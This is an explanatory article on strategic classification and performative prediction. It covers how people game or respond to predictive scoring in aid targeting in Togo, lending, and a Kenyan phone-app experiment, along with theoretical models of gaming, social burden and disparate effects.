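# How people respond strategically to AI predictions that allocate restrictions and benefits

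## When a prediction decides who is restricted and who is helped

Governments, banks, hospitals and police forces use statistical models to predict things about people, such as whether they are poor, infectious or unlikely to repay a loan. An official or a piece of software then acts on the prediction by paying a grant, ordering a quarantine, raising an interest rate or opening an investigation. Such a prediction can affect what people do, because anyone who knows of it or suspects it has a reason to respond. The response may make the prediction inaccurate or make it come true, and sometimes it is what the decision-maker hoped for.

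In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the worry about such effects to him. Machine learning took up the problem late because its standard theory assumes that a model's predictions cannot alter the source of the data. Research on the subject now goes by two names, strategic classification and performative prediction.

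### From phone records to a cash payment in Togo

In April 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of roughly 8 million people, launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people whose work had stopped in the pandemic lockdowns. It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (its smallest administrative districts). But Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing on wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they built to identify these people from phone records in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

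A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that a model uses as input. Togo's two mobile operators supplied logs of calls, text messages, data use and mobile-money transfers, and from these the researchers computed between 857 and 1,042 features for each subscriber, depending on the period. These features included the number of different people a subscriber contacted, the share of her calls that she made in each of the country's 40 prefectures, and her mobile-money balance before a transfer.

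The *label* is the true outcome or quality that the model tries to predict, in this case how poor a person is. The best measure of poverty is an item-by-item record of what a household consumes, but collecting this in a phone survey was not feasible. Interviewers instead called 8,915 subscribers in September 2020 and asked about their households and possessions, and a formula converted the answers into an estimate of daily consumption. Aid programmes widely use such formulas, called proxy means tests. This one explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in a national survey, so the labels used to train the phone model were fairly rough estimates.

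The *score* is the number that the model gives a person. An algorithm searched the survey data for patterns linking phone use to poverty, and the resulting model estimated the wealth of every subscriber on the network, including the millions who had not been surveyed. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) reports that the model scored 5.7 million people, or 70% of the population.

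The *threshold* is the cut-off at which a score triggers a decision. Novissi had money for 29% of the people in the eligible districts, so the threshold was set to include the poorest 29%, which in the phone survey meant an estimated consumption of about US$1.18 a day. A larger budget would have raised it. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which works through a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia, gives the same rule in symbols. The programme pays a household with features x if f(x) ≤ t, where f(x) is the household's estimated consumption and the programme's capacity determines t. In rural Togo, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, women received US$15.50 a month and men US$13, for five months.

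Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is a person who has the predicted quality but whom the model misses, which Aiken and colleagues call an error of exclusion. A *false positive* is a person the model wrongly selects, an error of inclusion. In their simulation of the rural programme, the phone model found 47% of the truly poor. Out of 1,000 subscribers, 290 are poor and 290 get paid, but only about 136 are in both groups. About 154 poor people therefore get nothing, while about 154 better-off people receive the money. The two numbers match because the budget covers only as many payments as there are poor subscribers, so each payment to someone above the line leaves one poor person without.

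Strategic behaviour can't have contributed much to those errors. The scores were based on calls made between March and September 2020, before the rural programme opened in November. Callers had little reason then to expect anyone to estimate their poverty from phone records, but they would have reason to expect it in a second round.

### What people can do about a score

For comparison, Aiken and colleagues tested a simpler rule that Togo did not use, which would have paid the people who spent least on calls and texts over the preceding months. They warned that people might game this rule if a programme used it repeatedly. Call time cost about nine US cents a minute, and a shopkeeper who wanted next year's grant could wait for others to ring her or borrow her brother's phone, which would lower her recorded spending but leave her as well off as before.

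This is *gaming*, which means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the label. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might count books, and parents might then fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Gaming can involve lying, but neither the parents nor the shopkeeper lied.

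*Improvement* is a change in a feature that also changes the label for the better. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a student who switches schools to get a higher class rank with one who spends more time studying. Both want to be admitted, but only the extra studying makes a better student. Podimata calls a feature causal if changing it changes the label, and a proxy otherwise. A decision-maker would like to reward only changes to causal features, but she may see only that each student's score went up.

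The terms "gaming" and "improvement" fit poverty programmes badly, because people qualify for payments when their income falls. Someone who turns down work to stay under the income limit is not gaming the prediction, since her label really changes, but it changes for the worse, so this is not improvement either.

*Concealment* means withholding information that the model uses. Someone might name three contacts to a tracer and leave out a fourth, or not mention a second job. People can also leave the system that collects the data by deleting an app, changing a SIM card or no longer claiming a benefit. Leaving damages the model more than a single missing fact, because it removes both the person's features and their label from the records. If the decision-maker retrains the model on those who stayed, it will be trained on a different population from the one it is applied to.

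The cases so far involved people trying to change their score, but people can also act on a forecast and change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient is likely to return soon after discharge, the hospital arranges a preventive intervention, and he stays well, which makes the forecast self-defeating. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling and also makes it look accurate. In both cases the institution acts, and the patient may never learn that a forecast existed. Patients could also game the readmission model. A patient who knows that "high-risk" people get more follow-up care might exaggerate his symptoms in the discharge interview, and if the extra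 care works, the same prediction has been both gamed and self-defeating.

Theorists usually assume that a person picks her *best response*, the action that brings her the most benefit under the rule she faces, after subtracting the effort and expense it takes. But Podimata concedes that people seldom have full information about the rule, and a phone user in rural Togo is unlikely to be able to work out how a thousand features combine into a prediction. People may still respond to a rumour about the rule or to a mistaken idea of it.

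### Looking eligible and looking harmless

People who would benefit from being on one side of a threshold want to look eligible, but the system can score them only if it has data on them. Novissi's model could score only subscribers who had made at least one outgoing transaction in the months before. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations matched no phone record, probably because people had signed up with new or little-used SIM cards, and these registrations received no poverty score. Collecting data can also use part of a programme's budget. In the Ethiopian example in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, a scorecard survey costs about US$13 per household, compared with a transfer of US$100, and the programme must pay for the survey before it can target a household individually.

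If the score leads to a restriction, the incentive reverses. People want to look harmless or, where that is difficult, to stay out of the data. Someone who leaves their phone at home can avoid quarantine because the phone never registers as having been near an infected stranger. Concealment is then the obvious strategy, though it makes little sense for most of Novissi's applicants, who would lose their aid payment if their data were missing.

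Benefits and restrictions also differ in which errors people are likely to complain about. In a cash programme, a false positive gives money to someone who did not strictly qualify, and she has no reason to complain. In a quarantine system, a false positive keeps a healthy person stuck at home, and he does have a reason. A poor farmer whom the cash programme's model overlooked may appeal, whereas an infectious traveller whom the quarantine model overlooked may not know he is infectious, and if he does know, he has a motive to keep quiet. A decision-maker who judges a system by the complaints it attracts will therefore tend to hear about people wrongly denied benefits or wrongly restricted, and little about people who wrongly received benefits or escaped restriction.

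Real systems mix the two incentives. The same person may apply for a loan and for aid in the same month, and want to look well off in one application and poor in the other. Where a welfare agency runs a fraud model alongside its eligibility test, a claimant has to look needy enough to qualify without looking unusual enough to be flagged.

### Two warnings from economics and two theories

The British economist Charles Goodhart first put forward Goodhart's law in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The law, as repeated in Goodhart (2006), is that a pattern in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The Lucas critique gives a reason for this. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the equations of an economic model summarise how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes, so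 a model fitted under the old policy is no guide to the effects of a new one. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", which conflicts with keeping a scoring rule secret to protect it.

Hardt and colleagues modeled Goodhart's worry as a game in a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2016. In this game, called *strategic classification*, the decision-maker publishes a scoring rule, people change their features when the benefit outweighs the effort or expense, and the decision-maker tries to choose a rule whose decisions will still match people's true labels. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework with fewer assumptions. It assumes only that the data depend on the model in use, so a different model leads to a different mix of features and labels, and it leaves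 open why this happens. This framework is closer to Lucas's critique than strategic classification is, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) places the problem it studies at the heart of that critique.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework, which also covers situations where nobody is trying to game the prediction. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Drivers who follow a navigation service onto the fastest road can jam that road without trying to mislead the service. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use the driving example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* to argue that the framework is more than a restatement of Goodhart's law.

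The theories also disagree about what can change when people respond to a prediction. In the original version of strategic classification, the features change and the label stays the same. In performative prediction, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, either can change, so the framework can include a patient who recovers because a model flagged him. Fybish and Susnjak write that strategic classification mainly affects the features and that the model's probability distribution "is usually assumed to be unchanged". The link between features and outcomes does survive for the features people had before they reacted, but it breaks for the features that end up on file, which are all the decision-maker has. For example, a houseful of unread books does not predict what a houseful of books used to predict.

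A theory that explains why people change their behavior can predict how much they would change it under an untried rule, if its assumptions about the effort and expense of changing are roughly right. With a more general theory, which assumes only that the data respond to the model, researchers have to find out the response some other way, often by deploying a model and observing what happens. The terminology is not settled, and Podimata treats the two terms as names for a single field.

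Benefit targeting, contact tracing, fraud scoring and predictive policing combine these elements in different ways. In predictive policing, for instance, how the police react matters as much as how anyone else does. Perdomo and colleagues note that a forecast of where crime will happen influences where police go, and their presence may deter the crime.

| System | What the model predicts | What follows | Who can react, and how |
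|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit targeting | Whether a person or household is poor enough to qualify | A payment, or none | Applicants can change or misstate features such as possessions or phone spending; some may earn less in order to qualify |
| Contact tracing | Whether a person has caught an infection from a contact | Quarantine or a test | Infected people can leave out contacts; anyone can avoid the app; contacts who stay at home prevent further infections |
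| Fraud scoring | Whether a claim is false or a claimant has undeclared income | An investigation or a stop to payments | Claimants can alter what they declare, begin to declare honestly, or give up claiming even when they are entitled |
| Predictive policing | Where crime will happen, or who will be involved | Patrols or checks | Offenders can move elsewhere or desist; residents can report less or more; officers can record offences that they would otherwise have missed |

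## How people game a published score

Hardt and colleagues model strategic classification as a game between Jury, the decision-maker, and Contestant. Jury commits to a rule and Contestant then responds, an order of play known in economics as a Stackelberg game. The researchers study how well Jury can do when the rule is public, and leave aside the option of hiding it.

### The game, move by move

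In the simplest version, the decision-maker knows how features are spread across the population, which people are qualified, and what it costs a person to swap one set of features for another. She announces a classifier f, which gives f(x) = 1 (acceptance) or f(x) = 0 (refusal) for any features x. A person with features x considers every x′ that she could present instead, and picks the one that maximises

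f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The decision-maker sees only x′ and applies f to it. She wants the decision to match the label that the person had at the start. Since she can work out everyone's best response in advance, she chooses the f that will be most accurate after people have moved.

Anyone whom the rule already accepts will stay put. Anyone else looks for the cheapest acceptable x′ and moves there if the cost is below 1, the value of acceptance. (Hardt and colleagues write the two outcomes as +1 and −1, so in their paper acceptance is worth 2.)

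In a simple example, a lender looks only at a rating of each applicant's banking history, from 0 to 10. Applicants are spread evenly over that range, and those at 5 or above would repay. An applicant might raise her rating by opening accounts and moving money between them, which has no effect on whether she would repay. Each extra point costs her 0.5 and the loan is worth 1 to her, so she will raise her rating by at most two points.

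If the lender sets the threshold at 5, which would be right if nobody gamed, everyone who started at 3 or above gets a loan. The applicants who started between 3 and 5, a fifth of the total, will default. If she sets it at 7, only people who started at 5 or above can afford to reach it, so she again lends to everyone who will repay and nobody who won't. But an applicant who started at 5.5 now has to spend 0.75 to get a loan they would have repaid anyway.

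The lender could choose a threshold of 7 only because she knew that a point costs 0.5. Podimata notes that the literature generally assumes the decision-maker knows this cost. If a point actually costs 2, the lender has overestimated gaming. Applicants will raise their scores by only half a point, and a threshold of 7 will wrongly refuse everyone between 5 and 6.5, or 15% of all applicants. The naive threshold of 5 would have wrongly accepted only 5%. The model also assumes that applicants find their best response, which experiments can test.

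### What the decision-maker can compute

With one feature, the lender has to find only one number. With fifteen features the possible rules are too many to search, and Hardt and colleagues' main result identifies a class of costs for which the problem shrinks back to one number. They call a cost *separable* if it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)},

so that one part depends only on where a person ends up and the other only on where she starts. Books are an example: going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50, and getting rid of books costs nothing. In the lender's case c₁ and c₂ are both half the rating.

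Under separable costs, everyone who needs to move can go to the same acceptable point, the one with the lowest c₂, because it minimizes the cost of moving from any starting point. The other acceptable points therefore don't affect who gets in, and any rule admits the same people as one that accepts every point whose c₂ is at least some threshold t. To find a good t, the decision-maker takes a sample of people whose labels she knows and works out the highest t that each would find worth reaching. She then counts the mistakes each of these candidate thresholds would produce in the sample and publishes the one with the fewest.

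Given enough examples, this method comes as close as the decision-maker likes to the best accuracy any published rule could achieve. It also runs quickly, even when the true pattern would be too complicated to learn directly. But the best achievable accuracy may still be poor. If people can change a feature without effort or expense, the decision-maker loses whatever information it carried, and the method cannot recover it.

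Other cost functions are much harder to handle. Hardt and colleagues extend the method to the minimum of k separable cost functions, as when people have k different ways to cheat, but the computing time grows exponentially with k. For cost functions in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a very large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved fast. This is hard because accepting one x′ also admits everyone who can reach it, so the decision-maker can't judge any point separately from its neighbours. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore studies how hard it is to reach a weaker target, a "strategic local optimum", which is a rule that is only the best among similar rules.

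More flexible models do not solve the problem. Much of the theory concerns linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A neural network can draw far more intricate boundaries, but people can still move across them to be accepted. Suppose the only qualified people lie between 4.5 and 5.5 on the lender's scale, and people will move up to 2 points in either direction to be accepted. Accepting even the single value 5 then lets in everyone from 3 to 7, which is three unqualified people for each qualified one. The most accurate rule is therefore to refuse everyone, even though a flexible model could have identified the qualified people perfectly if nobody gamed it.

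A lender can more easily keep out a narrow band of people. If only people rated between 4.5 and 5.5 would default, the lender can accept only ratings of 2.5 or below and 7.5 or above, and nobody in the band can change their rating enough to qualify. Creditworthy people just outside the band can, but they have to go to the trouble of doing so.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. They used their judgement to set the cost to a spammer of each change to a review. Removing a link or phone number got a high cost because it loses revenue, and changing the number of words got a cost near zero. Their rule beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier, once spammers gamed even a little. It still did so when the costs given to the algorithm were somewhat wrong, which suggests that it can tolerate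 modest errors in estimating them. But a formula generated the spammers' changes, so the experiment didn't test how real spammers behave.

### Who pays for a robust threshold

The lender's accuracy figure does not include the 0.75 that a qualified applicant spends to prove she is qualified. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that does in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. The *social burden* of a rule is the minimum each qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The burden is zero when the threshold is 5. When the threshold is 7, qualified applicants who start between 5 and 7 would spend 0.5 on average and the rest would spend nothing, so the burden is 0.2, or a fifth of the value of a loan per qualified applicant.

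Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. They assume that each person has some probability of being qualified, that features signaling a higher probability cost more to reach, and that moving to features signaling a lower one is free. As the threshold rises from its naive level, accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive threshold therefore imposes a larger burden. Hardt and colleagues look for the threshold at the peak of accuracy, which is also the most burdensome one that anyone could sensibly choose.

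A decision-maker can also choose an intermediate threshold. In the lender's case, moving the threshold from 5 to 6 removes half of the errors and imposes only a quarter of the burden that a threshold of 7 would. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people it wants to reach may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to set a low threshold, but every payment to someone who gamed the rule leaves less money for the people it was meant for. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by trading tips in private chat groups.

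So far every applicant has faced the same cost per point. A second group might be the same size and have the same spread of ratings but face a cost of 1 per point, perhaps because they have less spare money or nobody to tell them which accounts to open. They can raise their ratings by only one point, so a threshold of 7 excludes those who started between 5 and 6, all of whom would have repaid.

| Threshold | Low-cost group: accepted from | Burden | High-cost group: accepted from | Burden | Wrong decisions overall |
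|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.90 | 15% |

The correct threshold is 6 for the high-cost group and 7 for the low-cost group. At any threshold between them, the lender makes the same number of mistakes, all of them either lending to people in the low-cost group who will default or refusing people in the high-cost group who would repay. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds whatever weight the decision-maker puts on each kind of error, as long as she must apply one rule to both groups. Lenders usually must, because they can rarely set different thresholds by race or sex. The paper's example is college admissions, where richer applicants can buy coaching for the SAT, the American entrance test, and take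 it several times.

The lender is indifferent between 6 and 7 only because each point costs the same. Hu and colleagues show that, with groups like these, if each further point costs more than the last, the most accurate threshold suits the low-cost group, and the high-cost group bears all the errors. If each further point costs less, the most accurate threshold suits the high-cost group, and the low-cost group bears all the errors.

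Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring burden. The gap in burden between the two groups in the table is 0.05 at a threshold of 6 and 0.20 at 7. They prove that in such cases the gap never narrows as the threshold rises. It also widens when both groups face the same costs but the qualified members of one group have features that make them look less qualified. For example, a job applicant who is not a native speaker may make grammatical errors that would suggest carelessness in a native speaker.

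Researchers looked for this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold would leave more of them needing to raise their scores further. The researchers observed this difference in scores, but they assumed the cost of raising a score and did not measure what anyone had spent to do it.

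Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the high-cost group can leave both groups worse off. In the lender's example, say the threshold is 6 and the lender offers to pay half of the second group's costs. Both groups can now climb two points, so the lender can raise the threshold to 7 and make no mistakes. An applicant from the second group who starts at 5.5 used to pay 0.5 to reach 6, and now pays 0.75 as her half of the cost of reaching 7. One who starts at 6 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. In the first group, applicants between 4 and 5 lose their loans, and those between 5 and 7 pay more than before. Only the lender gains, provided that the errors she avoids are worth more to her than the subsidy. The same subsidy would have helped the second group if the threshold had already been 7, so a decision-maker who wants to help should commit to leaving the threshold where it is.

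### When the effort makes people better

Milli and colleagues grant that a burden may be acceptable if people's effort goes into improvement rather than gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can lead people to choose improvement, given that the decision-maker sees only the results of their effort.

Their main example is a student with a fixed amount of effort to spend and a teacher who sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks, cheating in the test raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 3 points to the one mark it affects. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the grade is the average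 of the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points to it and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5, so a student who cares only about the grade will study.

This stops working if the tricks raise marks too quickly. If each trick adds 5 points an hour, half an hour of cheating and half an hour of looking up answers add 2.5 points to each mark, which is more than an hour of study would add. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make study the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove the converse, that some rule induces the desired effort if people cannot swap it for another mix that raises their features further. They prove that a weighted sum of the features is then enough, so a teacher gains nothing from a more complicated scheme.

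The result applies to harmful effort too. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who has written about automated systems in American welfare. She is concerned that if a child-welfare risk score counts a family's use of food stamps and public housing, parents may turn down help they need to avoid seeming dangerous.

To design such a rule, the teacher has to know that studying produces learning and cheating doesn't. In many settings, nobody knows which actions lead to real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better programmers, or good programmers might just like to contribute. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers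 only if contributing improves their skills.

Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average label after people have responded to the rule, minus the average label before. If the difference is positive, they say the rule incentivises improvement; otherwise, they say it incentivises gaming. Because this is an average, a rule can count as improving even if many individuals game it. They prove that a general method for finding improving rules could also be used to discover which features cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery, which often cannot be done from past records alone. Intuition is an unreliable substitute, since the field evidence they cite suggests that rewarding punctuality can make employees less productive, even though the opposite sounds plausible.

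Scoring people on a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still lead them to improve. Miller and colleagues give the example of a test score, which is an effect of skill and does not cause it. If studying is the easiest way to raise the score, rewarding the score will produce skill. In their mathematical version, the rule uses only a non-causal feature, and people still improve because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. A decision-maker therefore needs to know which features are causal and how hard they are to change, separately and together, to tell whether a rule will produce improvement.

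*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who are unsure of the rule or of which features affect which. If they misjudge those effects, they may work hard at the wrong thing under a rule that would have steered a well-informed person correctly. The paper also replaces the grade with a pass mark, and people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability. A pass mark gives no reason for further effort to someone who is already safely above it or too far below to reach it.

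### When both sides keep adapting

In all of these models each side moves once, but real lenders revise their thresholds and real applicants hear from others what worked. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models large populations of lenders and applicants that keep adjusting to each other. It uses replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary biology in which any strategy that does better than average becomes more common.

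Lenders in the model are either moderate or strict. Good applicants can spend 5 on strengthening their application, and would repay whether or not they do. Bad applicants would default unless they really improve, which also costs 5. They can instead fake an improvement for 1. A moderate lender can't tell fake improvements from real ones. A strict lender recognises fakes, but also rejects good applicants who haven't strengthened their application and bad applicants who have really improved. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, and the lender earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 50 if she defaults.

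With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, all 8,000 starting mixtures that Couto and colleagues tried ended in the same place. Every lender was strict, every good applicant paid to prove herself, and every bad applicant faked and got nothing for it. This is the lender's threshold of 7 again, reached by trial and error without anyone calculating a best response. (The bad applicants go on faking in vain only because the main model gives them no option of doing nothing.)

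When Couto and colleagues then let moderate lenders recognise fakes, 96% of starting mixtures ended with moderate lenders, good applicants who paid nothing extra and bad applicants who improved. But this result requires perfect detection, which they concede is a strong assumption and which real audits can only approximate.

The proposed alternative is *recourse*, telling refused applicants what would have got them accepted. In this version, strict lenders accept bad applicants who improve and still catch those who fake. When the model started from an even mixture, all the bad applicants ended up improving, but about 65% of lenders were strict and good applicants still had to strengthen their applications. When it started with mostly moderate lenders and mostly honest improvers, it cycled. While nearly all lenders were moderate, faking was worthwhile and spread. The losses made lenders stricter,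 and bad applicants went back to improving. But strict lenders were losing good customers who had not strengthened their applications, so lenders became moderate again and faking returned.

Surprisingly, faking can succeed more often when lenders adapt faster. In the version without recourse or better detection, a second endpoint is possible if good applicants are common enough. At that endpoint, all lenders are moderate, good applicants pay nothing extra, and every bad applicant fakes and gets a loan. With 85% good applicants and a gain of 20 on each repaid loan, 30% of starting mixtures ended there when lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, and 52% did when lenders adapted five times faster.

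The payoffs probably explain this. Even if every bad applicant fakes, a moderate lender earns more than a strict one as long as at least about 44% of good applicants have not paid to strengthen their applications, because the strict lender turns those people away. Good applicants stop paying only once more than 90% of lenders are moderate. If lenders adapt quickly, they can all become moderate while many good applicants still haven't paid, and then nobody has a reason to change. If lenders adapt slowly, good applicants have already paid to satisfy the strict lenders, so a moderate lender accepts the fakers and gains little to offset the losses.

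Lenders still earn about 9.5 per applicant at this endpoint, compared with 17 when all of them are strict. Good applicants are better off because they save the 5. The outcome therefore mainly hurts lenders, and the result comes from one set of parameter values. "Retraining" here means switching between two fixed thresholds by copying more successful lenders, whereas a bank that retrains a model fits it to new data. Couto and colleagues note that faster updating instead lowered the risk for both sides in a 2021 model by Zrnic and colleagues, which had a single decision-maker. They suggest that competition between lenders may explain the difference, but neither model is enough to determine how often a lender should retrain.

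## How people responded to scoring rules in experiments on benefits

In models of gaming, people know the scoring rule and find their best response to it. Researchers have tested this assumption in Kenya, where an app paid people for using their phones the way high earners do, and in Indonesia, where interviewers for a poverty census asked households about their televisions. People reacted in both countries, but many Kenyans who had to guess the rule guessed wrong, and the Indonesians changed what they told interviewers rather than what they bought.

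### A phone app that paid people for looking rich

Lending apps in Kenya decide how much to lend by scoring the way people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. One swindler tested a lender for months with 30 SIM cards until he understood how it approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment with an app that imitated these lenders. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), revised some of the estimates. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people based on a prediction of their income, intelligence or another trait.

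Researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi. An app ran in the background on their phones and recorded more than 1,000 features, including calls, texts, battery use and installed apps. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new "challenge", and participants received their payment by mobile transfer a week later.

The researchers first measured how hard each feature was to change. In some weeks a participant received a flat sum whatever she did, which showed how she normally used her phone. In other weeks the app paid her for a single feature, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the feature and the rate at random. Sometimes the rate was negative, so each call cost her money.

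To turn the responses into costs, they assumed that each further change is harder than the last. Changing a feature by Δ costs a person ½cΔ², where c is a number that is higher for features that are harder to change. If the app pays β per action, she continues until one more action costs her as much as it pays, which happens at

Δ = β / c.

The table gives some of the estimates, and what they imply for a typical person who earns one cent per action.

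| Feature | Estimated c | Extra actions per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | practically none |

Receiving texts was almost as easy as sending them, perhaps because people can ask their friends to write. The individual estimates are imprecise. In the raw data, paying a cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16. Taken together, though, the payments clearly changed the features they rewarded, and the responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment rate, as the formula requires. Penalties seemed to have less effect than rewards, but the researchers tried few of them.

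People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported tech skills explained little of this variation, since people who reported advanced skills found it only 9% easier on average.

### Building the response into the rule

An ordinary regression looks for the weights β and the constant α that bring α + βx as close as possible to the label y, where x is how people behave when nothing depends on it. The *strategy-robust* estimator replaces x with the behaviour that the rule itself will produce. It minimises the average of

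[y − α − β(x + β/cᵢ)]²,

where cᵢ is person i's cost of changing the feature. The term β/cᵢ is her best response, so the method judges each candidate rule on the data that would exist after people had reacted to it.

If everyone found it equally hard to change their behaviour, they would all shift by the same amount and the decision-maker could correct for it by adjusting α, as the lender did earlier by raising her threshold from 5 to 7. Accuracy suffers because some people can change more easily than others. If one person sends thirty fewer texts to get the money and her neighbour changes nothing, a rule that uses few texts as a sign of income will wrongly rank the first above the second. The estimator therefore tends to reduce the weight on easily changed features, where these differences are largest. It can also increase a weight if the people who game most easily are those who ought to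 receive more.

For income, the standard method (LASSO, a regression that keeps only a few features) produced a rule that paid 301 shillings, plus 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, minus 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.121 for each evening text, because the number of evening texts is a little harder to change. Based on estimates of how hard each behavior is to change, the standard rule would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust rule about three fewer.

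In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as being a high earner. The researchers randomly chose whether the app used the standard or the robust rule and whether people saw it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The table reports the typical error (the root mean squared difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual trait), averaged over all the traits.

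| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, nothing at stake | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction if people see the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the scoring rule raised its error by 23% for the standard rule and 11% for the robust rule. A decision-maker who replaced a hidden standard rule with a disclosed robust one would see error rise by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The estimate of this last increase in the 2020 version was about 8%, which is compatible with 9.3% given a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

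When the rules are disclosed, the robust rule's advantage is statistically significant across all the traits together but not for income alone, where its error was $3.48 against $3.68 for the other rule. Practice could also have affected the results, since many participants had earlier earned money for changing the same features. The gap remains about as large, at $4.11 against $4.68, in an analysis that excludes these participants, reported in an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026).

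A more serious limitation is that phone use hardly predicted income in this group. The phone-use features explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so in ordinary weeks a flat payment to everyone would have been only about 1% less accurate than a rule based on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people respond to a rule, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a useful rule would lose when they respond.

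The model also predicted far more damage to the standard rule than occurred ($7.78 against $4.64). The 2026 appendix suggests that the method works by avoiding easily gamed rules, even though it doesn't accurately predict the amount of gaming. If so, a decision-maker may not need precise estimates of what it costs people to change their behavior. The researchers asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to guess how much Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), yet in simulations a rule based on them cut the error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 error of a rule based on the measured costs. The guesses made no difference for intelligence.

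Lenders more often deal with gaming by retraining their models. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the costs they had measured, it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The retrained model for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than one that was never retrained.

### Guessing at a hidden rule

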